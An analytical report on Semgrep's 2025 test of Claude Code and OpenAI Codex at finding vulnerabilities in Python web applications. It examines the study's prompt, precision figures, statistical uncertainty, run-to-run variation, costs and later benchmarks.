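# Semgrep's 2025 test of Claude Code and OpenAI Codex at finding software vulnerabilities

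## What Semgrep tested and how

On 2 September 2025 the code-security company Semgrep published a test of how well two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, find security vulnerabilities. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code in a loop. Semgrep's researchers ran both agents on 11 open-source Python web applications and checked all 445 of their reports by hand. According to Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), 67 of the reports described real vulnerabilities: 46 of Claude Code's 330 (14%) and 21 of Codex's 115 (18%). Semgrep does not say how often the two agents reported the same flaw, so the number of distinct vulnerabilities may be lower than 67. The researchers concluded that both agents were already useful but produced many false reports.

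Romain Gaucher, Vasilii Ermilov and Clint Gibler wrote the study, Gibler said in *AI Code Analysis, AWS Detection Engineering, Anthropic Threat Intel Report*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

### Semgrep's stake in the result

Semgrep's main business is static analysis, which examines source code for flaws without running it, traditionally using fixed rules. A simple rule might flag every call to a risky function. A more elaborate method, taint tracking, follows untrusted input, such as text from a web form, from where it enters the program (the source) to where it can do harm (the sink), and flags the path if nothing along it makes the input safe.

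In February 2025, the core of Semgrep's platform was a static analysis engine, and SiliconANGLE's *Code security startup Semgrep reels in $100M from investors* (2025) put the company's total funding at $204 million. Semgrep also sells AI features on top of the engine. Many of them run on Claude, according to Anthropic's customer story *How Semgrep delivers AI-powered code security with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, and at least one had earlier run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Semgrep therefore competes with coding agents that look for vulnerabilities, and it is also a customer of Anthropic, one of the two companies whose agents it tested.

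Semgrep found, roughly, that agents show promise but are weak at what static analysis does well, so buyers need both. That is the most convenient finding for a company that sells static analysis, but it may well be true, and the study's counts by type do add up to its totals. Ten weeks later, Moxon (2025), in *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection*, used the study to promote a new Semgrep product that combines a language model with the company's engine. Moxon compared one customer's result with the product (61% of reports were real) to the study's 22% for Claude Code on the same type of flaw, although the two figures come from different code. Moxon also gave Claude Code's share of false alarms as 88%, where the study has 78%, a slip that favours the product.

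### Six types of vulnerability

Semgrep asked the agents about six common types of web vulnerability. In two of them the program lacks a check, or has a broken one:

- Authentication bypass: an attacker reaches pages or functions that should require a login without properly logging in.
- Insecure direct object reference (IDOR): a user reaches someone else's data by changing an identifier, such as a number in a web address, because the program never checks permission.

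The other four are data-flow flaws, where untrusted input travels to a place where it can do harm:

- Path traversal: an attacker supplies a file path that leads the program to open a file outside the folder it should stay in.
- SQL injection: the program pastes input into a database query, so an attacker can change what the query does.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): an attacker supplies an address and gets the server to send a request there, possibly to an internal system that outsiders cannot reach.
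- Cross-site scripting (XSS): the program puts an attacker's input into a web page without neutralising it, and another visitor's browser runs it as code.

The division matters because taint tracking suits data-flow flaws but mostly not missing checks. Semgrep's follow-up, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), gives the example of an ordinary four-line function that takes a user number from the web address, fetches that user's record and returns it. The function has an IDOR if the record holds a passport number, but not if it holds only a username meant to be public, so a reviewer has to know what the application is for.

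The same follow-up names one flaw that Claude Code found in Indico, an event-management system. An old programming interface let a logged-in user request a profile by number. The function overwrote the variable that held the requester with the person whose profile they wanted. Its permission check therefore tested whether the profile's owner could modify their own record, so it always passed. OSV's *CVE-2025-59034* (2025), the public record of the flaw, dates from 10 September 2025 and gives it a medium severity of 4.3 out of 10. Indico's developers fixed it in version 3.3.8.

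### Why Semgrep built its own test set

Semgrep objected, among other things, to testing such tools on deliberately vulnerable teaching applications such as WebGoat and Juice Shop. Language models' training data probably includes the applications' code and many public write-ups of the answers. Comments, variable names and even file names in the code also reveal where the flaws are. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on a later AI vulnerability finder, makes a similar criticism of two standard test suites, Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark. Such clues let a model infer the type of flaw without analysing the code.

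Another complaint was that the test programs were too small. The security company XBOW publishes test applications for automated attack tools, but the 45 written in Python average fewer than 98 lines of code in three files. An agent can read the whole program at once, so it doesn't have to search, which is the hard part of the job.

Semgrep's researchers also distrusted tests that use old vulnerabilities from real projects, because both the vulnerability and its fix are public and a model may recognise them from memory. They preferred three newer academic benchmarks, but objected that EyeballVul isolates each vulnerability from the application around it and that SecVulEval and CyberGym cover C and C++ instead of web languages. CyberGym's task is also different. According to Gibler's tl;dr sec, the agent gets a description of a known vulnerability and has to write an input that triggers it.

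Semgrep's claim that its approach "is not contaminated by model training data" is only half right. The agents were looking for unpublished flaws, so the training data could not have included advisories or patches for them. But the code was public, and much of it was popular. *RealVuln* (2026), a later benchmark that uses 26 public Python repositories, acknowledges that some or all of them were probably in the models' training data. The same is probably true of Semgrep's 11 repositories.

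It is less clear how much that helps an agent. In September 2026 Semgrep had a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, rebuild features of real Python projects without network access. It found that 53% of the solutions closely resembled the projects' original code, according to Plushcap's *September 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blog posts. Models can evidently remember a good deal of public Python. But *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tried to get models to complete commit messages (developers' notes on their changes) from a well-known set of C and C++ vulnerabilities, and no model reproduced any of them. Neither experiment tested the models in Semgrep's study or involved searching for unknown flaws. The agents in that study probably had not memorised the answers but were somewhat familiar with the code, as they would not be with a company's private software.

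### The applications, the agents and the prompt

The 11 applications use Django, Flask or FastAPI, three common Python web frameworks. Together they have about 7,000 Python files and more than 800,000 lines of code, not counting blank lines and comments. Semgrep calls them large, but the smallest has about 2,000 lines and the largest 250,000. Semgrep withheld their names while it reported the flaws privately to the developers.

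Anthropic had released Claude Code to the general public only in May 2025, according to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026). Semgrep tested Claude Code version 1.0.32 with the model Claude Sonnet 4, and Codex version 0.2.0 with o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, at its high reasoning setting. Each agent got one run per application and vulnerability type, whether the application had 2,000 lines or 250,000, for a total of 66 runs per agent. Command-line settings let both agents work without stopping for permission. The Claude Code runs cost $114, or about $1.73 each. Semgrep could not track Codex's cost in a comparable way.

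The researchers also ran two side experiments, each on three applications. In one, they repeated identical runs to see how much the results varied. In the other, they tried Claude Code's built-in security review command.

The prompts differed only in the type of vulnerability they named. The researchers posed as a core developer of the application who had heard that "there are several" vulnerabilities of that type in the code, and asked the agent to find them all. The agent was to ignore third-party code, explain why each flaw was real, quote the relevant code starting from where a request enters the program, and perhaps give a clue about how to trigger the flaw. The prompt also told it to report the flaws in SARIF, a standard format for static analysis results, and then fix them, ending with "Don't ask for confirmation, just do it."

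This prompt is leading because its wording implies that the application contains several flaws of the given type. Semgrep had no evidence that this was true for every application and flaw type, and it would be surprising if it held for all 66 combinations. An agent that accepts the premise will keep looking until it has several things to report. Claude Code averaged 5.0 reports per run, of which 0.7 were real. Codex averaged 1.7 reports with the same prompt, so the wording cannot fully explain Claude Code's number. A neutral prompt, or one that allowed for an empty answer, might have cut the false alarms considerably, but Semgrep did not try one, so the possible reduction is unknown. The prompt also included a request for fixes, which took up some of the agent's limited working memory. It did not require the agent to prove a flaw by exploiting it.

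In November Semgrep wrote that the prompt "gave us a lower bound". That seems fair for the number of real flaws, since the agents found that many and could find more with a better prompt or several runs. The claim is weaker for the share of reports that are real, because a prompt that finds more flaws can also produce more false reports.

Semgrep's security researchers then triaged the reports, checking whether each one described a real vulnerability. They tested most of the reports on the running application, especially those about IDOR and authentication bypass. Many IDOR reports looked right but failed this test. The researchers also counted a report as a false alarm if it only proposed a safer way to write code that was already safe, such as a database query. Nine of Codex's 66 output files were not valid SARIF, but the researchers still counted the findings in them. Semgrep does not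 say how many people judged each report or how often they disagreed.

### What the percentages measure

Semgrep gives its results as a "true positive rate" and a "false positive rate", but does not use these terms in their usual statistical sense. Suppose an application has 1,000 places where a certain flaw could occur, and 20 of them contain it. A tool flags 50 places, and 10 of them contain the flaw.

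| Question | Calculation | Result | Usual name | Semgrep's 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the reports is real? | 10 / 50 | 20% | precision | true positive rate |
| What share of the reports is false? | 40 / 50 | 80% | one minus precision | false positive rate |
| What share of the real flaws did the tool report? | 10 / 20 | 50% | recall, or true positive rate | (not measured) |
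| What share of the sound places did the tool flag? | 40 / 980 | 4% | false positive rate | (not measured) |

Semgrep's "true positive rate" is the share of reports that were correct, which is precision, and its "false positive rate" is the remaining share. Moxon confirms this by comparing the study's 22% directly with a figure that the product post calls precision. Anthropic (2026) also uses "true positive rate" for a share of reviewed reports, on the dashboard of its programme for finding flaws in open-source software. A reader who takes the term in its statistical sense, as the share of real vulnerabilities that were found, will conclude that Claude Code missed 86% of the vulnerabilities in the 11 applications, which the study does not report.

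Calculating recall requires the total number of real flaws (20 in the example), and nobody knows that number for a large application in daily use. Teaching applications come with a list of their flaws, but Semgrep chose more realistic applications. Precision alone can mislead, because a tool that reports one obvious flaw and stops scores 100%. In the study, Codex had the higher precision, but Claude Code found more than twice as many real flaws.

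Later tests often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The tool in the example has an F1 score of 0.29. Semgrep reports all three measures in the 2026 benchmark discussed in its *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026).

### No baseline and no dataset

Semgrep did not run a conventional scanner on the 11 applications, which is odd for a company that sells one. It also did not have a human reviewer search them independently. The researchers write that the agents struggled with the kind of tracing that traditional engines "are usually built for", but they did not show that such an engine, including Semgrep's, would have done better on this code.

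Conventional scanners also raise many false alarms. Semgrep recommends its free edition for people "with a high tolerance for false positives", and when *SecureVibeBench* (2025) checked scanner alarms by hand, about half were false. That is well below the 86% for Claude Code, but the comparison is weak because the alarms concerned different code, which AI agents had written for that benchmark. Researchers can run scanners and AI agents on the same applications, as *RealVuln* did in April 2026 and *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* did in October 2026 with the scanner Snyk Code.

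Semgrep promised to release the dataset and the names of the applications once the developers had dealt with the flaws. In July 2026, ten months later, the post still contained only that promise, and Semgrep does not seem to have released either. Indico is almost certainly one of the 11 applications, because its flaw is the only entry in Semgrep's public list of credited vulnerabilities that matches the study. An outsider can therefore check one of the 67 correct reports, but has to rely on Semgrep's judgment for the other 66 and for all 378 that its researchers rejected.

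## What the agents found, by type of vulnerability

Claude Code and Codex had similar precision overall, but each did much better on some types of vulnerability than on others. The table uses Semgrep's counts to show how many reports identified real vulnerabilities, out of all reports, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 6/58 = 10% (5–21%) | 5/37 = 14% (6–28%) |
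| IDOR | 13/59 = 22% (13–34%) | 0/5 = 0% (0–43%) |
| Path traversal | 5/36 = 14% (6–29%) | 8/17 = 47% (26–69%) |
| SQL injection | 2/38 = 5% (1–17%) | 0/5 = 0% (0–43%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8/65 = 12% (6–22%) | 8/23 = 35% (19–55%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 12/74 = 16% (10–26%) | 0/28 = 0% (0–12%) |
| All types | 46/330 = 14% (11–18%) | 21/115 = 18% (12–26%) |

Semgrep rated about 20 of the 67 real vulnerabilities as high severity, but did not say which types they belonged to.

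Semgrep did not measure recall, the share of real flaws that each agent found, but the counts set an upper limit on it. Both agents searched the same code, so if neither reported the same flaw twice, the number of distinct flaws of each type is at least the larger of the two agents' counts. Those larger counts add up to 49, so Codex, with 21, found at most 43% of the real flaws. It reported none of the 13 IDORs or 12 cross-site scripting flaws that Claude Code found. Claude Code missed at least three of the eight path traversal flaws that Codex found.

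### Does AI grasp context but fail on data flows?

Semgrep summed up its results as "AI Grasps Context, Chokes on Flows". Its main evidence was that Claude Code scored 22% on IDOR, compared with 5% on SQL injection and 16% on cross-site scripting.

There is good reason to expect such a split, since judging whether a check is missing requires knowing what the application is for. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) argue in *ABSENTIA* that a language model can infer the purpose from the code, while a fixed rule cannot.

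The full table gives the summary little support. Pooling the two missing-check types (authentication bypass and IDOR) and the four data-flow types gives:

| Group | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Missing checks | 19/117 = 16% | 5/42 = 12% |
| Data flows | 27/213 = 13% | 16/73 = 22% |

Claude Code was slightly more precise on missing checks than on data flows, while Codex was more precise on data flows. Neither gap is convincing, because if each agent's true precision were the same in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 37% of the time for Claude Code and about 18% for Codex. The results for individual types also don't follow the pattern the summary suggests. Authentication bypass was Claude Code's second-worst type, and Codex's two best types were both data-flow flaws.

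Semgrep's researchers saw the model fail to follow data between the server's code and the browser's, a common route for cross-site scripting. It also treated fixed values as user input and missed places where the server had already made the input safe. Path traversal and request forgery may be easier to find because a file name or address often passes through only a little code before the program uses it. If so, vulnerabilities should be harder to find when the relevant pieces of code are far apart, including those caused by missing checks. Semgrep did not measure how much code the data passed through, but its later work on IDOR is relevant to this explanation.

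### How little the small counts settle

Several of the most striking percentages rest on very few reports. A Wilson interval gives a range of true precision that is reasonably compatible with an observed count. For $k$ real reports out of $n$, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

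When $k = 0$, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For Codex's 0/5 on IDOR, the upper limit is 3.84/8.84, or 43%. Even if Codex's true precision had been the same as Claude Code's 22%, there would have been a 29% chance that all five reports were false. Five reports are therefore too few to estimate Codex's precision well, though Codex clearly missed the IDORs that Claude Code found. The estimate from Codex's 8/17 on path traversal is also imprecise, with an interval from 26% to 69%.

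None of Codex's 28 cross-site scripting reports was correct, which is much stronger evidence. If Codex had matched Claude Code's precision of 16%, the probability of all 28 being false would have been about 0.7%. Yet when Semgrep listed Codex's worst results, it named SQL injection and IDOR, with five reports each, and omitted cross-site scripting.

These calculations overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every report as independent. Reports on the same application share its design and coding conventions, and sometimes stem from a single mistake. The clearest example is PY-APP-002, one of Semgrep's anonymous applications, with about 60,000 lines of code, where all ten of Claude Code's IDOR reports were real. All seven of its IDOR reports on PY-APP-007, the largest application, were false.

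PY-APP-002, one of the 11 applications, supplied 10 of Claude Code's 13 real IDORs. Without it, Claude Code's precision falls from 22% to 6% (3/49) on IDOR and from 16% to 8% (9/107) on all missing checks combined. Its precision on data flows was 13%, so its apparent strength on missing checks came from this one application. The 13% still includes any data-flow reports on PY-APP-002, because Semgrep did not publish those by application.

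### Where the permission check was

In November 2025, Vasilii Ermilov, who co-wrote the study, discussed the IDOR reports again in a follow-up post for Semgrep. The post added a run of Codex with a newer model, GPT-5-Codex. That run produced 44 reports, of which 2 were real (4.5%). Together with the 59 reports from Claude Code and 5 from the original Codex run, this made 108 reports, of which 15 were real and 93 were false.

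Ermilov sorted them by where the application checks permission:

| Where the check is | Claude Code | Codex, o4-mini | Codex, GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 11/16 | 0/0 | 0/5 |
| In the same function or file | 3/6 | 0/4 | 1/25 |
| Spread across several files, or in custom role logic | 0/19 | 0/1 | 1/10 |
| Applied automatically by the framework or other shared code | 0/18 | 0/0 | 0/4 |

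Claude Code's column contains 14 real reports, but the table of totals in the same post gives 13, as the September study did. The total is 59 reports either way, so Semgrep seems to have counted one report as real in one place and false in the other. Semgrep does not explain the difference, which is too small to change the pattern.

Semgrep concluded that the models do best when all the relevant logic is in one place. Of Claude Code's reports, 14 of 22 were real when the check was absent or nearby, and none of 37 were real when it was elsewhere. This difference partly follows from how the categories are defined. If an application has no check at all, a report of a missing check is correct unless the developers meant the data to be public. If a working check exists in another file, the same report is wrong by definition. The table is good evidence about why Claude Code raised false alarms,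 because in about four-fifths of them a check existed elsewhere in the application. It can't be used to estimate how often Claude Code would notice a real flaw in a check spread over several files, because nobody knows how many such flaws there were.

PY-APP-002 also strongly affects these results. Claude Code had at most 14 real reports, with 10 on that application and 11 in the "no check" row, so at least seven of the reports in that row came from PY-APP-002. Outside that application, Claude Code's score in the row was between 1/6 and 4/9.

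GPT-5-Codex does not fit the pattern. It scored 1/30 where the check was absent or nearby and 1/14 where it was elsewhere. Twenty-four of its 42 false alarms concerned code whose protections were all in one function or file, which is supposed to be an easy case. The conclusion about "LLMs" is therefore based on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

Later experiments suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding the right code to read. Duarte and colleagues' agent found 3 of 30 known access-control flaws when undirected, but the same model found 19 when led through each application route by route. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites Semgrep's follow-up for the claim that agents struggle when permission logic spans several files. But in the paper's own tests, Claude Code and Codex, both running on a newer DeepSeek model, flagged 92% and 97% of vulnerable endpoints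 when pointed at them one at a time.

### A false alarm and a real flaw

One of Semgrep's simplified examples shows how a hidden check leads to a false alarm. A function receives a project's number from a web request, passes it to a helper function and sends the result to the user. The function itself doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see the project, so the model reported an IDOR.

After loading the project from the database, the helper calls a method of the project class that compares the owner's ID with the current user's, and it rejects the request if they differ. To reach the right answer, the agent had to follow two calls, from the function to the helper and from the helper to the project class. Semgrep writes that telling the model to look for the application's permission system can help, though it usually takes several prompts.

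Checks that the framework applies automatically are even harder to trace, because there may be no call to follow. In another example, a page for administrators appears to be open to everyone, but it inherits login and administrator checks from a parent class. Other false alarms involved no hidden checks. A user really could change a number in the address and see someone else's data, but the application was meant to make that data public.

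The flaw that Claude Code found in Indico, CVE-2025-59034, lay entirely within one function, which confused the person making the request with the owner of the profile. In outline:

```
user = the person who is logged in
user = the person whose profile was requested
refuse unless "user" may modify "user"
```

The remedy is to keep the two people in separate variables and compare them.

A reviewer who looked only for the presence of a permission check would have passed this function. Such flaws are common. Of the 112 previously unknown access-control flaws that Yang and colleagues found in popular applications, only 40 involved no check at all. Semgrep says that conventional scanners would typically miss the Indico flaw without a custom rule. It then wrote such a rule as an example, which was easier because it already knew what to look for.

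The practical harm was modest. According to GitHub's *Indico may disclose unauthorized user details access via legacy API* (2025), an attacker with just an ordinary account could read profile details but not change anything. The developers described the old interface as "most likely unused anyway" and suggested blocking it as a stopgap. Indico's *Changelog* records that in July 2025 the developers had closed another way to collect basic user details by number, while noting that looking up some users is normal for a tool used mainly for academic events. Neither document mentions an AI tool, so the credit to Claude Code depends on Semgrep's account.

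### Harmless suggestions and harmful fixes

Claude Code often suggested rewriting database queries that were already safe. Semgrep considered these false alarms less serious than other errors because the changes would make the code sturdier, but it did not say how many there were. They could account for a good part of the 36 false SQL injection reports, in which case the 5% precision makes Claude Code look worse at recognizing SQL injection than it was.

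Semgrep also prompted the agents to fix what they found, and the fixes varied in quality. For IDOR, Claude Code proposed credible permission checks modelled on ones elsewhere in the application. But one fix in PY-APP-006 was incomplete because it did not reuse the application's existing authorisation class.

Semgrep found several cases, especially in browser JavaScript, where the model's fix broke code that was already safe. The code already escaped its output, which means it replaced characters such as "<" with codes so that the browser would display them instead of treating them as instructions. The fix escaped the output again, so visitors would see the codes themselves on the page. Similarly, if the model wrongly flagged public data as exposed, a fix could lock people out of pages they are supposed to see. Applying every suggested fix without review could therefore make an application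 worse.

### The built-in security review

Semgrep also tried `/security-review`, a command that Anthropic had added to Claude Code in August 2025. Semgrep ran it on all the code in PY-APP-002, PY-APP-003 and PY-APP-008. It reported a single cross-site scripting flaw across all three, although the main experiment had found ten real IDORs in PY-APP-002 alone.

The command's instructions largely explain this. The prompt file, *security-review.md*, gives the model the changes on the current branch and instructs it to find vulnerabilities that those changes introduce. The file also includes the instruction "Do not comment on existing security concerns," but every flaw Semgrep was looking for already existed. Reports are limited to flaws the model is more than 80% confident an attacker could exploit, and hardening advice is excluded. A separate step then rechecks each finding and discards any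 that score below 8 out of 10 for confidence.

Semgrep's trial gives little evidence of how well the command reviews new changes, which is its main purpose. Semgrep acknowledged that purpose but still called the command "pretty mid", which seems harsh on this evidence. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* added to the confusion by telling developers that the command would "search your codebase for potential vulnerabilities", which sounds like a review of everything. The trial does show that a clean result on an old application is very weak evidence that the application is secure.

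### What a real vulnerability cost

The 66 Claude Code runs in the main experiment cost $114, or about $0.35 per report and $2.48 per real vulnerability. In 2026, Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* put the cost at $0.77 for Claude Opus 4.8 with a guided prompt, at 71% precision, but it used a different benchmark.

The $2.48 does not include the time people spend sorting real reports from false ones, which is the larger expense. Semgrep did not publish how many hours it spent on this. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings from a conventional scanner at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, and about three-quarters of the warnings in the study were false.

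If reviewing each report took 15 minutes, Claude Code's 330 reports would need 82.5 hours, or about 1 hour 48 minutes per real vulnerability. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is $108 of labour for every $2.48 spent on the model. Codex's 115 reports would need about 29 hours, or 1 hour 22 minutes per real vulnerability. Claude Code's SQL injection reports would need 4 hours 45 minutes per real vulnerability, because only one in 19 was correct.

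Checking an IDOR report probably takes more than fifteen minutes. Tencent's warnings concerned programming errors such as division by zero, which a developer can often confirm or rule out by reading the code. Semgrep's researchers had to test most of the IDOR reports on a running application, which meant installing it and creating suitable accounts.

Software can do some of this work. In the same study, Du and colleagues found that combining a language model with static analysis removed 94–98% of the false warnings while keeping most of the real ones, and every method they tested cost at most about 12 cents per warning. The combined method probably wouldn't do as well on warnings about missing permission checks, because a model that overlooks a check in another file when searching for flaws could easily overlook it again when reviewing the report.

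## How much the results changed between identical runs

Each figure in the main experiment comes from a single run per application and vulnerability type, so a second run might have given different figures. Semgrep tested this on three of the applications by running the same IDOR-only prompt three times on each. It doesn't name the agent, but it was probably Claude Code, because Semgrep says the $114 cost it gives for Claude Code excludes these runs.

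Three runs on PY-APP-002 reported 3, 6 and then 11 vulnerabilities, and the lists only partly overlapped. If every two runs shared at least one finding and no list fully contained another, the three runs produced between 12 and 18 distinct findings. The longest list would then include 61–92% of these, and the shortest 17–25%.

On PY-APP-007, only the first run reported a missing permission check on search, and the second and third runs each had findings of their own. On PY-APP-006, the first run found a vulnerability in the user data API, while the later runs focused on the modules for event abstracts and notes. Those modules suggest that PY-APP-006 is Indico. If it is, the first run's finding may be CVE-2025-59034, and the other two runs may have missed a confirmed vulnerability.

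Semgrep did not say how many of the repeated findings were real, so the runs may have differed mostly in their false alarms. It also gave no figure for the overlap, reporting only "partial overlaps" in its November follow-up on how much IDOR findings vary from run to run. It published no repeats for the other five types of vulnerability. Nine runs show that the results vary, but are too few to estimate by how much.

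### What one different run could do to the headline

The main run on PY-APP-002 had ten findings, and that app was the source of 10 of Claude Code's 13 real IDORs. None of the three repeats had ten findings, so the main run was probably a fourth run, and its result could have been different.

If, hypothetically, the main run had returned 3 real IDORs on PY-APP-002 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, Claude Code's IDOR precision would have been 6/52 (12%) instead of 13/59 (22%). IDOR would have dropped from its best vulnerability type to its fourth-best of six, behind cross-site scripting, path traversal and request forgery, and the headline that AI "grasps context" would have lost its main support. The 12% is also just below the original figure's 95% interval (13–34%), which does not account for one run adding or removing seven related reports.

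### Why identical runs differ

Semgrep blames the variation mainly on two things that happen as an agent's context (the text the model can take into account at once) fills up. One is "context rot", in which the model becomes less reliable at using what is already there. The other is compaction, in which the agent's software replaces the conversation so far with a summary, which can lose details such as function names and file paths.

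Both effects are real. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, on simple tasks of constant difficulty, and performance fell as the input got longer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code automatically summarises a conversation near the context limit, then rereads up to five of the files it had opened. However, a file of more than 5,000 tokens (word fragments) comes back only as a file path.

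These effects explain why an agent misses things, but the differences between runs also require some source of randomness. Without it, the agent would open the same files, write the same summary and lose the same details every time.

The obvious source of this variation is random sampling. A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each one at random from several likely candidates. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, none of which involved compaction. Runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. They diverged even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely token, because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. One agent solved 34% of the tasks on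 an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 53% of the tasks at least once but only 16% every time.

Small differences between runs grow because they lead the agent to search different places. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. Only the second fixed the bug. The runs on PY-APP-006 seem to have diverged in a similar way, since they reported flaws in different modules. Semgrep wrote in June 2026 that models left to explore a repository miss up to 90% of its endpoints, the addresses at which an application accepts requests. An agent that examines so little of an application can easily examine a different part on the next run.

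Results can also vary when the model examines the same code in every run. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules, rather than the model, to choose which code to examine. The rules selected the same 8,115 places in Pillow, a Python imaging library, and GPT-5 mini judged them in ten identical scans. Each scan reported 125 to 147 problems, but the ten scans together reported 243 distinct ones. Only 56 appeared in every scan, and 55 appeared in just one. Nearly all the variation came from the model changing its verdict on the same code. Wu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex security scanner ten times on the same code, and its findings overlapped even less, though the two systems report findings at different stages.

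Semgrep did not separate these causes. Its one example of lost context is the incomplete fix in PY-APP-006, where the agent may have read the authorisation class it should have reused and lost it in a summary, or may never have opened the file. Repeating the prompt on PY-APP-009 would have helped separate the causes, because its 2,000 lines fit easily into the context and compaction could hardly have caused any variation. Semgrep instead repeated the prompt on three applications with 60,000, 110,000 and 250,000 lines.

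The effect of compaction is hard to isolate, even in experiments designed to study it. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions that agents took after a summary with those they took when given the full history. It argues that lost facts are only part of the problem, since the agents could look them up again, but it does not fully separate the possible causes. Most likely, sampling made Semgrep's repeated runs diverge and the choice of files widened the gap. Compaction may have widened it further, by an unknown amount.

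### Missed findings, duplicate tickets and repeated scans

Security teams often load scan results into software that tracks each vulnerability until someone fixes it. Semgrep points out that this software often treats a vulnerability as gone when a later scan doesn't report it. But a coding agent may have missed a flaw that is still there. When the next scan finds it again, the software opens another ticket for the same flaw.

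A model's total score can stay the same between runs even when its individual findings change. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability, using five prompts per plugin in each of three rounds. One model, Qwen 3.5, scored exactly 35% in every round, but for half of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt, it found the vulnerability in some rounds and missed it in others.

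Newer models' results still vary between runs. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how one of Anthropic's strongest models reported different numbers of issues, and ranked their severity differently, when given the same prompt. A team that fixes the most severe problems first could therefore have different priorities after each scan.

One advantage of this variation is that repeated scans find more issues. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* recommends running several scans on the same code for this reason. *Mjolnir* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding flaws in firmware and hardware designs, reports that five scans with one model found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan.

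The number of new findings falls quickly with each extra scan. In the Pillow experiment, a second scan added 32 findings on average and a third added 18. Three scans recovered 76% of what all ten found, and five recovered 86%. Each scan cost about $161. Semgrep's runs were much cheaper. Three runs for every application and vulnerability type would have cost about $340 instead of $114, but people would also have had to check the extra reports, and checking was already the larger expense.

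The additional Pillow findings may not all be real vulnerabilities, because Wu and colleagues did not test them on running code. They did know of 21 vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers disclosed and patched later, but the fixed rules passed only five of these to the model. Ten scans together caught four of the five, while a typical scan caught one. More scans could not have caught the other 16, because the model never received them.

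Repeated runs may also help with triage, if real flaws recur more often than false alarms. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's own scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run.

However, agreement with a vendor's scanner is not the same as being right. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection in a function that only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues consider probably real. A model can make the same mistake in every run, but recurring findings still deserve earlier attention.

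### Semgrep's July 2026 audit

In July 2026 Semgrep looked at consistency again in an audit of its own IDOR benchmark. The audit was meant to show whether models reason about flaws or merely recognise familiar-looking code. Each model made five scans of one repository, the hardest of the benchmark's four, which contained 27 known IDORs.

Semgrep ran three tests of the models' reasoning. In the first, it patched each flaw that a model had found, for example by adding the missing ownership check, and scanned again to see whether the finding disappeared, which it always did. In the second, it renamed functions and variables without changing what the code did, so a sound finding should have remained. In the third, it used safe code that resembled the vulnerable code, such as a similar function that only administrators can reach. The models almost never flagged this code, scoring 0.97 to 1.

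The table gives the renaming scores and the results of the repeated scans. The first three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Semgrep Multimodal, the company's own product, combines a model with static analysis.

| Model | Renaming | Stability | Real IDORs found in five scans | Average recall per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 7 of 27 | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 6 of 27 | 14% |
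| MiniMax M3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 5 of 27 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 4 of 27 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 4 of 27 | 15% |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.6) | 0.78 | 0.93 | 6 of 27 | 21% |

Semgrep does not give a formula for stability, but all six values match the average share of real IDORs found per scan, counting only those the model found at least once. Kimi K2.7 found seven, which could have appeared 35 times over five scans. If they appeared 22 times, stability is 22/35 = 0.63 and average recall is 22/(5 × 27) = 16%, as in the table. If this is the formula, the score is based on only four to seven flaws per model and excludes false alarms, so a model could score 1.00 while reporting different false alarms in every scan.

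More consistent results were not more complete. GPT-5.5 found the same four flaws in all five scans and missed the same 23. Kimi K2.7 found about as many per scan, but not always the same ones, so it found seven different flaws in total. Neef and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the same result in all three rounds for 95% of the combinations, but it also had the most combinations in which it never found the vulnerability.

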